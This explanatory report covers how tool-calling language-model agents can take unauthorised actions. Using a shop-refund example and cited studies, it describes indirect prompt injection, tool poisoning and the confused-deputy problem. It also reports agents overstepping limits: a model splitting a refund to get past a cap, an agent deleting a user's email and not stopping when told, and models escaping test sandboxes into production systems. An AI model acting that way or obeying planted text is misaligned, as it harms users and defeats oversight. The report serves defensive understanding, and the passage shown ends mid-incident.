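# Language models that call tools: how unintended actions arise, and why checking the output afterwards cannot prevent them

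## What happens when a language model calls a function?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Function calling connects the model to other software, so that text it produces can trigger a database query, a payment or a command on a computer. Developers call each connected piece of software a tool, or a function. They call the model an agent when it runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A model with a refund tool can issue refunds rather than just describe them, so a mistake in its text can cost somebody money.

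Function calling arrived in commercial models on 13 June 2023. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo trained to detect when a request needs a function and to write the arguments for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model turns a request to email Anya about coffee next Friday into a call to a function named `send_email`, with a recipient and a body. At launch, OpenAI advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting publicly or making a purchase.

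### One call, step by step

For example, a shop might run a support agent on its website. The shop's developer gives the agent three tools: `look_up_order` fetches the details of an order, `issue_refund` pays money back to the customer's card, and `send_email` sends a message from the shop's address. A customer writes that the mug in order 48213 arrived broken and asks for her money back.

Before the user writes anything, the developer describes each tool in a short definition, with a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a list of parameters with their types. For `issue_refund`, the parameters might be an order number and an amount. OpenAI explains in *Function calling* that its system inserts these definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. The model receives the definitions as text and never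 receives the code behind the tools.

The ordinary program around the model, the harness, then drives the loop:

1. The harness sends the model the three tool definitions and the customer's message.
2. The model writes a tool call, here a call to `look_up_order` with the number 48213.
3. The harness parses the call, finds the function of that name and runs it with the arguments that the model wrote.
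4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model writes another call, and the harness runs that one too, until the model produces a response with no call in it. That response is the final answer, and the customer reads it.

With the order details in its context, the model might write this on its second pass:

```json
{
  "id": "call_02",
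  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "48213",
    "amount": 18.50
  }
}
```

The fields follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The harness uses the identifier to match the result to the call, the name specifies the tool, and the input holds the arguments. OpenAI uses slightly different field names for the same content. A third pass would produce a call to `send_email`, and a fourth would produce the final answer, so this complaint takes four runs of the model and three runs of a function. A single response can also contain several calls, and OpenAI tells developers to assume it will when they write their harness.

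When the model finishes writing the JSON above, nothing has happened to anybody's card. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works* that "The model never runs anything on its own." The call is text, which the harness can run, drop, alter or hold. The developer can therefore place a check between the request and its execution, and can let the delay last as long as they like. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a support agent proposes to cancel an order. The run pauses, the application stores its state, and a person later approves or rejects the cancellation, after which the same run resumes where it stopped.

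A careless harness can accidentally run code written by the model before anything checks it. In *Function calling using LLMs* (2025), Prakash, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, builds a shopping agent whose code compares the function name in each call with three permitted functions and can run no others. Prakash recommends this over `eval`, a Python command that executes whatever text it receives. But the sample code uses `eval` to read the model's arguments. If those arguments contained working Python code, the harness would execute it while parsing the call, before the call could be checked.

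Developers can also constrain what the model writes. In OpenAI's strict mode, the arguments reliably fit the function's definition, so a parameter of type number receives a number. But the type definition can't ensure that the number is correct, for example that the shop owes this customer 18.50.

The function runs with the harness's credentials, since the model has none of its own. When `issue_refund` contacts the shop's payment provider, it presents the shop's key, and the provider receives much the same request as if an employee had pressed a button. For the order database, the developer can have the harness log in as the shop, under a service identity that can open every customer's orders. Alternatively, the harness can log in on behalf of the customer in the conversation, so that the database can refuse access to anyone else's data. *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use*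 (2024), by an engineering team at Microsoft, describes both arrangements and gives an example in which a user searching for transactions adds the words "Consider my user_id is 456". If the model copies that number into the call, a search under a service identity can return another person's transactions.

Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers rather than in the developer's harness. Execution has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives any record of the call. There is still a gap between request and execution, but it occurs inside Anthropic's system, where the developer's code is not normally involved.

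### Side effects and commit points

A tool call has a side effect when it changes something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file, sending a message or moving money. `look_up_order` doesn't change the shop's records, whereas `issue_refund` and `send_email` exist to produce side effects.

Every side effect has a commit point, the moment when it becomes lasting or visible to others and the system can no longer simply discard it. The term comes from databases, which treat a group of changes as provisional until the program commits them. If the program crashes before then, the old data stay in place. The shop's refund reaches its commit point when the payment provider accepts the instruction, and the email reaches its own when the message leaves the shop's mail server.

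With simple tools, the function runs and the effect commits at practically the same instant. A developer can pull the two apart. Suppose `send_email` puts each message into an outbox that waits ten minutes before sending. The function has run and has returned its result to the model, and the message is still in the shop. (If that result is the single word "sent", the model will probably tell the customer that an email is on its way, which for ten minutes is not quite true.)

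### Tools that read, tools that write, tools that run code

How much a call can change depends first on the kind of tool. A read tool, such as `look_up_order`, fetches information. A write tool makes a specific kind of change. For example, `issue_refund` can pay out money, possibly far too much, but it cannot delete the product catalogue. An execution tool runs code that the model has written, so its side effects can include anything that code can do with the access it has.

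A developer can give a model a tool that executes code while thinking of it as a tool that only reads data. For example, OpenAI's 2023 announcement includes the function `sql_query`, which takes a query in the database language SQL to answer questions such as how many orders a company placed last month. That question only requires reading the database. But because the argument is code, the same tool will delete the orders if the model writes a query that deletes them and the database account has permission to do so.

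A developer who plugs in other people's tools needs to know which kind each one is. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets applications discover and call tools, provides optional labels for this. They record whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. If a tool is unlabelled, each label defaults to the riskier value. The protocol's contributors stress on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the labels are only hints, because a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

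A tool correctly labelled read-only can still send data outside the shop. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `fetch_page` so that the agent can consult a courier's tracking page. Each fetch sends a web address to a computer that somebody else operates. If the model requests a page whose address ends in the customer's name and street, that computer's operator receives both, although no record in the shop has changed. The model might make such a call by mistake or because of a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Because the request itself can carry data out, the protocol's specification recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call.

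Tools that act have become a large part of what developers connect to models. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of downloads that went to tools for acting on the outside world, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65%. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. Downloads don't show whether anyone ran a tool, and the count excludes private tools, such as a shop's own refund function. Despite these limits, the trend is probably real. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads.

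In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic instead looked at a random sample of 998,481 calls from its public programming interface. Nearly half were for software engineering. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is emailing a customer, which the shop's agent does routinely. The percentage is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call on its own, without seeing the customer's wider system. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

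### Four places for a check

A developer can place a check at four points in the loop. Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, offers all four and calls them user input, tool call, tool response and output. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the checks in its own agent-building kit, describes the same four, as does Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, which covers a separate framework. In the broken mug example, the four points are as follows.

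| Place for a check | Position in the loop | What the check examines |
|---|---|---|
| User input | When the customer's message arrives | The complaint about order 48213 |
| Proposed call | After the model writes a call, before the harness runs it | `issue_refund` with its order number and amount |
| Tool result | After the function has run, before the model reads the result | The order details, or the payment provider's confirmation |
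| Final answer | After the last call, before the customer reads the answer | The message telling her about the refund |

A pre-call check is a check on the proposed call. In this report, an output control is a check on the tool's result or the final answer, both of which come after the tool has run.

The check can be crude. One of OpenAI's examples rejects any call whose text contains "sk-", a sign that the model is about to pass a secret key to a tool. Another sends the user's message to a second model, which judges whether it asks for help with mathematics homework. A check can also be a person with an approve button, as with the cancelled order. At the shop, the check might be one line of code that refuses refunds above fifty euros.

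In Microsoft's Foundry, developers turn on checks separately for user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, and a check on one does not cover the others. Microsoft describes an agent with a filter for violent content set only on user input and output. Foundry then scans what the user writes and what the user finally reads, but not what the model sends to its tools or what the tools send back.

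## Why does access to tools turn a wrong output into an unauthorised act?

If a support model wrongly writes that the shop has refunded a customer, an employee can apologise and correct the sentence, but if it calls `issue_refund` with the wrong order number, the money goes to a stranger. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, states that once models have tools, manipulation that used to produce incorrect text causes incorrect actions. The same is true of mistakes made by a model that nobody has manipulated.

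An act can be unauthorised even though every computer involved permits it. The payment provider accepts any refund request that carries the shop's key, so a 500-euro refund for an 18.50-euro mug can be technically authorised. For the shop, though, the refund is unauthorised if nobody there decided to make it or would have agreed to it.

### When the model makes a mistake

A customer writes that her mug arrived broken but leaves out the order number, which the `issue_refund` tool requires. If the model makes up a plausible number, such as 48200, instead of asking her for the real one, and that order exists, the refund goes to whoever placed it. OpenAI's strict mode would not prevent this, because 48200 is a well-formed order number.

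The model can also have all the facts it needs and still use the wrong one. If the customer bought a mug in order 48213 and a teapot in order 48231, the model may look up both orders and then copy the teapot's order number into the refund for the mug.

Ambiguous requests are harder to classify. Another customer writes, "My mugs keep arriving broken, I'd like a refund." He has ordered three times and wants a refund only for the latest order, but the model refunds all three. An employee might have understood the request the same way, though most would have asked before refunding all three.

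### When somebody manipulates the model

A dishonest customer can plant an instruction for the model (a prompt injection) by typing into the chat that the manager has approved a 500-euro refund.

An attacker can also plant instructions in material the agent reads, without taking part in the conversation. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose an honest customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent uses `fetch_page` to open the courier's tracking page. Somebody has added an instruction to that page, in white text on a white background, to email the customer's order history to a certain address before answering. The harness adds the page's text to the conversation, as it does with any tool result, and the model may then write a call to `send_email`. The customer sees an ordinary answer about her parcel. In a recruitment example from The Record, an applicant hides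 an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve it for interview.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses the weakness as a formula. A prompt *p* describes the task, and *d* is the data for that task. The software joins them into one string, *p*‖*d*, and the model computes *F*(*p*‖*d*). In the paper's example, *p* is an instruction to inspect a bug report and fix the problems, and *d* is the report. Whoever writes the report can put instructions in it. In the parcel example, *p* is the shop's standing instructions together with the customer's question, and *d* is the tracking page.

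The model processes that string as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Harnesses usually label which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence. Training can make a model likely to favour the developer's instructions over a sentence on a web page, but it can't guarantee that it will.

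Databases had a similar problem, which engineers solved. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a surname. Badly written software pastes the text into a query, and the database runs the command. The fix is to send the query and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever find an equally complete fix for language models. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* mentions several partial ones: detecting injection attempts, training models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like one, and marking for the model which text is data. The NCSC says these all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

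*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is mathematically impossible in a transformer, the usual design for a language model, if nothing else in the architecture separates instructions from data. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and instructions and data get embeddings in the same space. The paper compares this to a computer that keeps programs and data in one memory, where only outside enforcement can separate them. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't rule out a model that resists 999 injections out of 1,000, or a different architecture that prevents them all.

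*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tries a different architecture. The researchers trained two versions each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the same data. The ordinary version read the system prompt, the user's input and the model's own response as one stream, while the other read each in a separate stream. The paper reports that the versions with separate streams were better at resisting injection attacks placed in the user's input, although neither version had any security training. That is encouraging, but two models with four and seven billion parameters are weak evidence for how a large commercial model would behave. Separate streams also can't distinguish a customer's request from somebody else's email that the customer pastes into the chat, because both arrive in the same stream.

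Even a model that never followed instructions in its data would have to rely on some of the information there. If the courier's page lists the parcel as crushed on arrival, the shop wants the agent to consider that when deciding whether to give a refund. Someone who can edit the page can therefore get a refund by adding a false statement, without including any instruction.

### When the model takes a route nobody allowed

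Suppose the shop's owner has the harness refuse refunds above 50 euros because she wants to review larger ones herself. An 80-euro teapot arrives broken. The model requests a refund of 80 euros, and the harness returns an error that mentions the limit. The model then makes two calls for 40 euros each, and both go through.

The owner's review, which was the whole purpose of the limit, has not taken place. The model's information is correct, no one has fed it false information, and the customer gets what the shop owes her.

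A tool that runs code gives a model many more ways to act without authorisation. If `look_up_order` fails because the agent's account has no access to old orders, a model that can run commands might search the server for an administrator's password and log in with it.

Developers do want some of this persistence. When a search for "Anna Schmidt" returns nothing, a useful agent tries "Anna Schmitt". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an agent should infer helpful steps but not invent new authority. The survey acknowledges that the two are hard to distinguish, because many useful tasks require the agent to plan and to interpret ambiguous requests. The man with the broken mugs, for example, gave the agent a reason to refund something, and the agent decided for itself that this reason justified three refunds.

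### The confused deputy

All these calls succeed because the harness makes them with the shop's authority, and the payment provider cannot tell whether the refund originated with the owner, the customer or a line of white text on a tracking page.

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Tymshare's billing records were there too, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the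 file for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite BILL, and the billing information was lost.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its licence, and couldn't tell the operating system which one to apply to each write. It was supposed to write the statistics under its licence and the debugging output under the user's authority. The compiler was a deputy for two parties and confused their powers. The parts of this story correspond fairly closely to those of a tool call.

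| At Tymshare | At the shop |
|---|---|
| The user who supplies a file name | The customer, or whoever planted text on the courier's page |
| The name of the billing file | The arguments of the call, such as an order number and an amount |
| The compiler | The agent, meaning the model and its harness |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The shop's key for the payment provider |
| The operating system, which checks the licence | The payment provider, which checks the key |
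| The overwritten billing records | A refund that nobody approved |

Hardy also finds that nobody was obviously to blame. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. In his account, it became wrong when the staff added the licence, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The shop can quickly make the same mistake by adding a tool. If an agent reads tracking pages and can only answer questions, planted text may lead it to give a wrong answer. If a developer then adds `issue_refund`, the same text can cost the shop money, even though the code that fetches pages hasn't changed.

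*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the confused deputy. Let *R* be the set of permissions, each written as a pair of a requester and something that requester may access. An agent acts as a confused deputy when (*user*, *target*) is not in *R*, (*agent*, *target*) is in *R*, and the agent accesses the target on the user's behalf. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The agent has access for administrative work, and if it runs the query, the employee sees everyone's pay. The definition also fits a customer who asks the shop's agent for somebody else's order. In the parcel example, though, the customer is allowed to see her own order history, and the author of the white text is not. The definition covers that case only if the attacker takes the user's place in it.

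Agents are also harder to secure than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to three differences. First, an agent's decision depends on the wording of its input and partly on chance. The compiler would have overwritten BILL every time, so a single test with that name would have revealed the flaw. A model may refuse a planted request nine times and comply on the tenth. Second, the malicious request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler's user had to type it as a command. Third, the authority passes through a longer chain of people, companies and programs.

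The paper illustrates the chain with an agent that delegates work to other agents. A user asks it to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the user only wanted a summary. The second agent has a valid payment credential, so its tool makes the payment. The payment service can confirm which program is calling, but it never receives the restriction, so it can't check whether the user authorised the payment.

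Tymshare added a command that let the compiler state whether it was using its own licence or the user's authority. With this change, the user's request for BILL would have failed. A developer could add a similar field to every tool call to record whom the agent is acting for. But if the model fills in that field, planted text can influence it as easily as it influences the amount. The NCSC accordingly calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Software that the planted text can't influence has to record whose authority applies.

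### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, calls the flaw in such systems "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction. By this definition, the flaw is in the system the developer built, so an agent can have it for years before its model makes a serious mistake.

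OWASP traces the flaw to one or more of three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality.** The agent's tools can do things that its task doesn't require. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and installs a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions.** The account behind a tool has more access than the tool needs. For example, a tool intended to read data logs in to the database with an identity that can also update, insert and delete records.
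- **Excessive autonomy.** The system carries out high-impact actions without independently verifying and approving them. For example, a tool deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

A tool can have excessive permissions without having excessive functionality. Suppose `look_up_order` logs in with an account that can delete orders, but its code only runs a fixed search. The extra permission then has no effect. If a developer later replaces the search with an open-ended tool such as `sql_query`, with the same account, the model can delete the orders.

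All three root causes appear in OWASP's example of a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plugin the developer chose can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The theft requires a plugin that can send mail, an account that permits sending, and a system that sends without asking the user.

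OWASP says excessive agency is usually triggered by prompt injection or by invented content, which it attributes to badly written prompts or a poorly performing model. The split refund for the teapot involved neither. It arguably still fits the definition of excessive agency, because the model's output was unexpected and the system acted on it, but one can doubt whether the model malfunctioned, since it got the customer her money.

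OWASP lists a separate risk, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which it defines as insufficient validation and sanitisation of a model's output before the system passes it to other components. In one example, the output goes straight into a system shell or a function such as `eval`, which executes it. Prakash's shopping agent had this flaw because it used `eval` to read the model's arguments. The 500-euro refund can happen without this flaw, since the call can be well formed and `issue_refund` can do exactly what its programmer intended. The fault in that case is that the agent could pay out 500 euros on its own.

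The two risks overlap in practice. OWASP's entry on output handling gives the example of a chat feature that writes database queries. A user asks it to delete every table, and nobody checks the query. The fault could equally lie in giving the feature's account permission to delete tables. OWASP's term "output" can also mislead, because it covers everything the model writes, including a tool call that hasn't run yet. Proper output handling in OWASP's sense therefore includes checks before the act, whereas an output control runs after it.

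OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models ranked improper output handling fifth and excessive agency sixth. In the 2026 edition, which appeared in early August, excessive agency rose to third and improper output handling fell to tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. OWASP's September announcement of the new list (OWASP, 2026) also quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, as saying that excessive agency is "now number three". Prompt injection is first in both years.

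These ranks are partly judgement. OWASP weighed practitioners' opinions against data on thousands of incidents, and the two can disagree badly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection so hard that few successful attacks reach public databases, which is plausible but would be hard to disprove if it were wrong. The ranking of excessive agency has firmer support, since Bargury singles it out as the risk on which the experts and the incident data agree most clearly. Improper output handling fell in the ranking, but that doesn't show it has become rarer, because a risk can drop when others rise past it.

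### Would a better model remove the problem?

These problems may disappear as models improve. A model that never invented an order number and never followed instructions hidden in white text could safely hold the shop's key.

A better model greatly reduces ordinary mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent issues 50,000 refunds a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A model that is ten times as reliable cuts the number of wrong refunds from 50 to 5, which a mug shop can absorb. But the largest possible refund stays the same, because it depends on what the shop's key and the tool allow. If a single refund of a million euros would bankrupt the shop, it needs a limit on refunds, however good its model is.

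A low success rate gives limited protection against attackers, because they can keep trying. If one planted message in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has about a 63% chance that at least one works. If a better model lowers the rate to one in 10,000, the attacker needs 10,000 messages for the same chance, and sending them takes little effort.

It's unclear whether a better model would take fewer unauthorised actions. Splitting the teapot refund in two took some ingenuity, and a more capable model will probably find more such tricks. But better training might also make it more likely to follow the purpose of a limit. Greater capability alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

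Developers may also give a model more authority as it becomes more reliable. A shop that lets its agent issue refunds this year may let it change prices next year. Errors would then be less frequent, but a single error could do more damage.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's advice in its 2026 list is to constrain what the model may do and to design the surrounding system on the assumption that somebody will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. The NCSC similarly recommends reducing both the risk and the impact of an attack. It adds, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Shops do much the same when they limit the refunds that even an honest and careful new employee can give at the till.

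## How often do tool-using models act beyond what they were allowed?

Nobody has a figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. Researchers have measured the behaviour in simulated offices and shops, where it is common. A few organisations have also published accounts of what agents did to real people and systems.

The most direct measurement comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (October 2026). In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they gave agents 286 simulated tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised.

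### What counts as unauthorised

Zhang and colleagues define the limits of each task in an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction (*I*), a list of criteria for completing the task (*C*), and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't cover (*O*). A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in *C*, and it oversteps if the agent takes at least one action in *O*. The 19.2% is the share of runs that overstepped.

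An agent can complete a task correctly and still do something it wasn't allowed to do along the way. In one task, the user wants to know why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code in a reply under the user's account and then reports the correct fix.

As with the teapot refund that the agent split in two, a run can count as overstepping even if nobody loses anything by it.

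The simulation deliberately leaves the unauthorised route open, so an agent with a tool for deleting files can delete files that the user wanted to keep. This is realistic. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a paper on agents that share a company's systems, points out that companies grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, even though the tasks they assign change hourly. An account for building software may be able to cancel any job in a project, even when the agent using it is assigned only one.

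The tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which a real agent exceeded its instructions. The researchers made 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Language models wrote much of the material, and two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks. Each task contains a reason to overstep, such as a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the assigned one, an approved procedure that takes longer than a shortcut, or a forged approval. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses anything on the list *O*.

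The test covered four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Each also ran in three harnesses (one from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and the open-source OpenHands), for a total of 24 configurations.

| Runs compared | Share with an unauthorised act |
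|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 10.5% |
| Highest configuration (GLM 5.3, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| The act would cause direct harm (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% |
| The act would cause no direct harm (same pairs) | 20.8% |
| The pressure is a malicious injection (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% |
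| The pressure is an ordinary one (same pairs) | 23.5% |
| The agent consulted the user before completing the task | 14.0% |
| The agent did not | 21.6% |

About nine in ten of the oversteps occurred in runs that also completed the task, so a developer who tracks only task completion would miss most of them. Across the 24 configurations, completion and overstepping rates were uncorrelated. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and had the worst record for overstepping. Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes overstepped and still failed the task. When asked to find a sales target in its workspace, it searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps before finishing.

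It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. More reasoning made no measurable difference overall. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (November 2026), a benchmark that involves no attacker, found that larger models within a family were not consistently better than smaller ones at staying within their limits. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, similarly attributes differences in how models cheat on its evaluations largely to how developers trained them, and not just to capability.

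How often a model oversteps also depends on the harness it runs in. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured in one product will hold in another.

The comparison between ordinary and malicious pressure is probably the most surprising result. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and has the same direction in all four models. It shows that a shop can have this problem without any attackers. But it doesn't establish that prompt injection is the smaller danger, because the malicious tasks use fixed texts, whereas a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails and try again.

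Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain. The researchers warn that this association may not be causal. Their simulated user always refuses what the contract excludes, but a busy shop owner might approve the same request without reading it.

### What 19.2% does not measure

Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known temptation to overstep, so they overstate the risk when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. Most requests to the shop's agent are more like "where is my parcel?", and the rate for those could be far lower. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the research, makes the same objection to treating the figure as the rate across all tasks.

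Other features of the test lower the figure. The researchers count only the actions on the list *O*, so they miss any overstep they didn't foresee. They also stop each run after 35 turns or about five minutes, which gives an agent fewer chances to go wrong than a day of work would.

Whether an agent has overstepped is sometimes debatable. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it about overstepping in 97. In one disputed run, a performer asked the agent to send the dates of his shows to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, the city and the ticket tier. The person counted this as overstepping, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

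*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* divides the behaviour into four kinds: accessing unauthorised data, using unpermitted tools, widening the objective, and continuing past the agreed time. In its tests, the most common failure was collecting too much data early in the task. Agents that separated planning from execution drifted less but completed far fewer tasks cleanly. A low rate of drift means little without the completion rate, because an agent that refuses to do anything never exceeds its authority.

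### When somebody attacks the model

Tests that involve an attacker came earlier. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a simulated environment for testing prompt injections on agents, along with defences against them. Zhang and colleagues drew on it when they built their simulated services. The scores in the original AgentDojo paper are for models from 2024, which developers have since replaced.

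Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026), in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, attacked four small open models with three to eight billion parameters. They used 172 requests, each requiring one correct call chosen from several tools. Every attack tried to make the model call an extra function whose code deletes a database table. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model wrote that call, so their rates measure how often models wrote the dangerous call rather than how often a table was deleted.

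In a direct injection, the planted text is in the user's request. In simple tool poisoning, the attacker adds it to the tools' descriptions. In renaming tool poisoning, the attacker puts text in both the descriptions and the tools' code, which the models in this experiment could read.

| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Granite 3.2 8B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls without an attack | 92% | 66% | 84% | 78% |
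| Success of direct injection | 94% | 58% | 56% | 0% |
| Success of simple tool poisoning | 95% | 23% | 12% | 51% |
| Success of renaming tool poisoning | 74% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Even without an attack, the models failed to write the correct call for between 8% and 34% of the requests. For IBM's two Granite models, resistance to one attack was a poor predictor of resistance to another. The older version followed the direct injection more than half the time and the newer version never did, but the newer version was four times as likely as the older one to follow a poisoned tool description.

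Dolcetti and colleagues then tried eight defences. Three change what the model receives. The first uses a separate program to pick the tool whose description most resembles the request. It cut the success rate of renaming tool poisoning on Qwen3 from 74% to 1%, but raised that of simple tool poisoning on Granite 3.3 from 51% to 99%. The second scrambles the names in the tools' code, with mixed results. In the third, a second model rewrites each tool's description from its code. This reduced the success rate of both kinds of tool poisoning to zero on all four models, but left direct injection about as successful as before.

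The other five defences try to detect an attack. Four of them use a small guard model for different checks:

- A check of the user's request caught every direct injection and raised no false alarms, but it caught no tool poisoning.
- A check of the tools caught every poisoned tool. It also raised a false alarm in 22% of the cases without an attack.
- A check that the call suits the request missed most of the successful simple tool poisoning, and it objected to 11% to 13% of cases without an attack.
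- A check that the available tools suit the request raised a false alarm in 47% of cases without an attack.

The fifth defence adds a secret mark to the name of each legitimate tool, which the attacker's function lacks. It detected every successful attack before the attacker's function could run. But Llama 3.2 often copied the marks incorrectly, so the false-alarm rate was 50% with that model, compared with 1% to 3% with the others.

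The secret mark works because the attack depends on a function that doesn't belong to the shop. The mark wouldn't help if planted text led the model to call the real `issue_refund` with the wrong amount. The perfect detection rates may not hold more generally, since each attack reuses the same planted text across all 172 requests, and an attacker who knew about the guard would presumably change the wording.

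Such attacks might be harder against a large commercial model than against these small ones. But a developer who runs one of these four models on the shop's own computer, perhaps to save money or keep customers' data in-house, faces roughly these odds.

### What agents have done to real people and systems

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. On 23 February 2026 she connected it to her real email. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages. SmarterArticles reports that it carried on after she told it to stop, and that she had to run to the computer it was working on because she couldn't halt it from her phone.

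The real inbox was much larger than the test one, and Yue's instruction apparently dropped out when the software compressed the conversation to fit what the model can process at once. Zhang and colleagues list this as one of their 14 kinds of pressure, in which a large volume of ordinary material causes the agent to lose an early detail that defined its limits. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. That reply doesn't establish why the agent violated the instruction, since her question had just put the instruction back in front of the model.

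This account is based on Yue's own posts. SmarterArticles doesn't mention whether she recovered the messages. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a while, so the loss may not have been permanent.

The more serious cases occurred while developers and a government institute were testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The models were taking CyberGym, a test of how well models can find new vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face could shut the models out, but it could not restore the privacy of any information they had already read.

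OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

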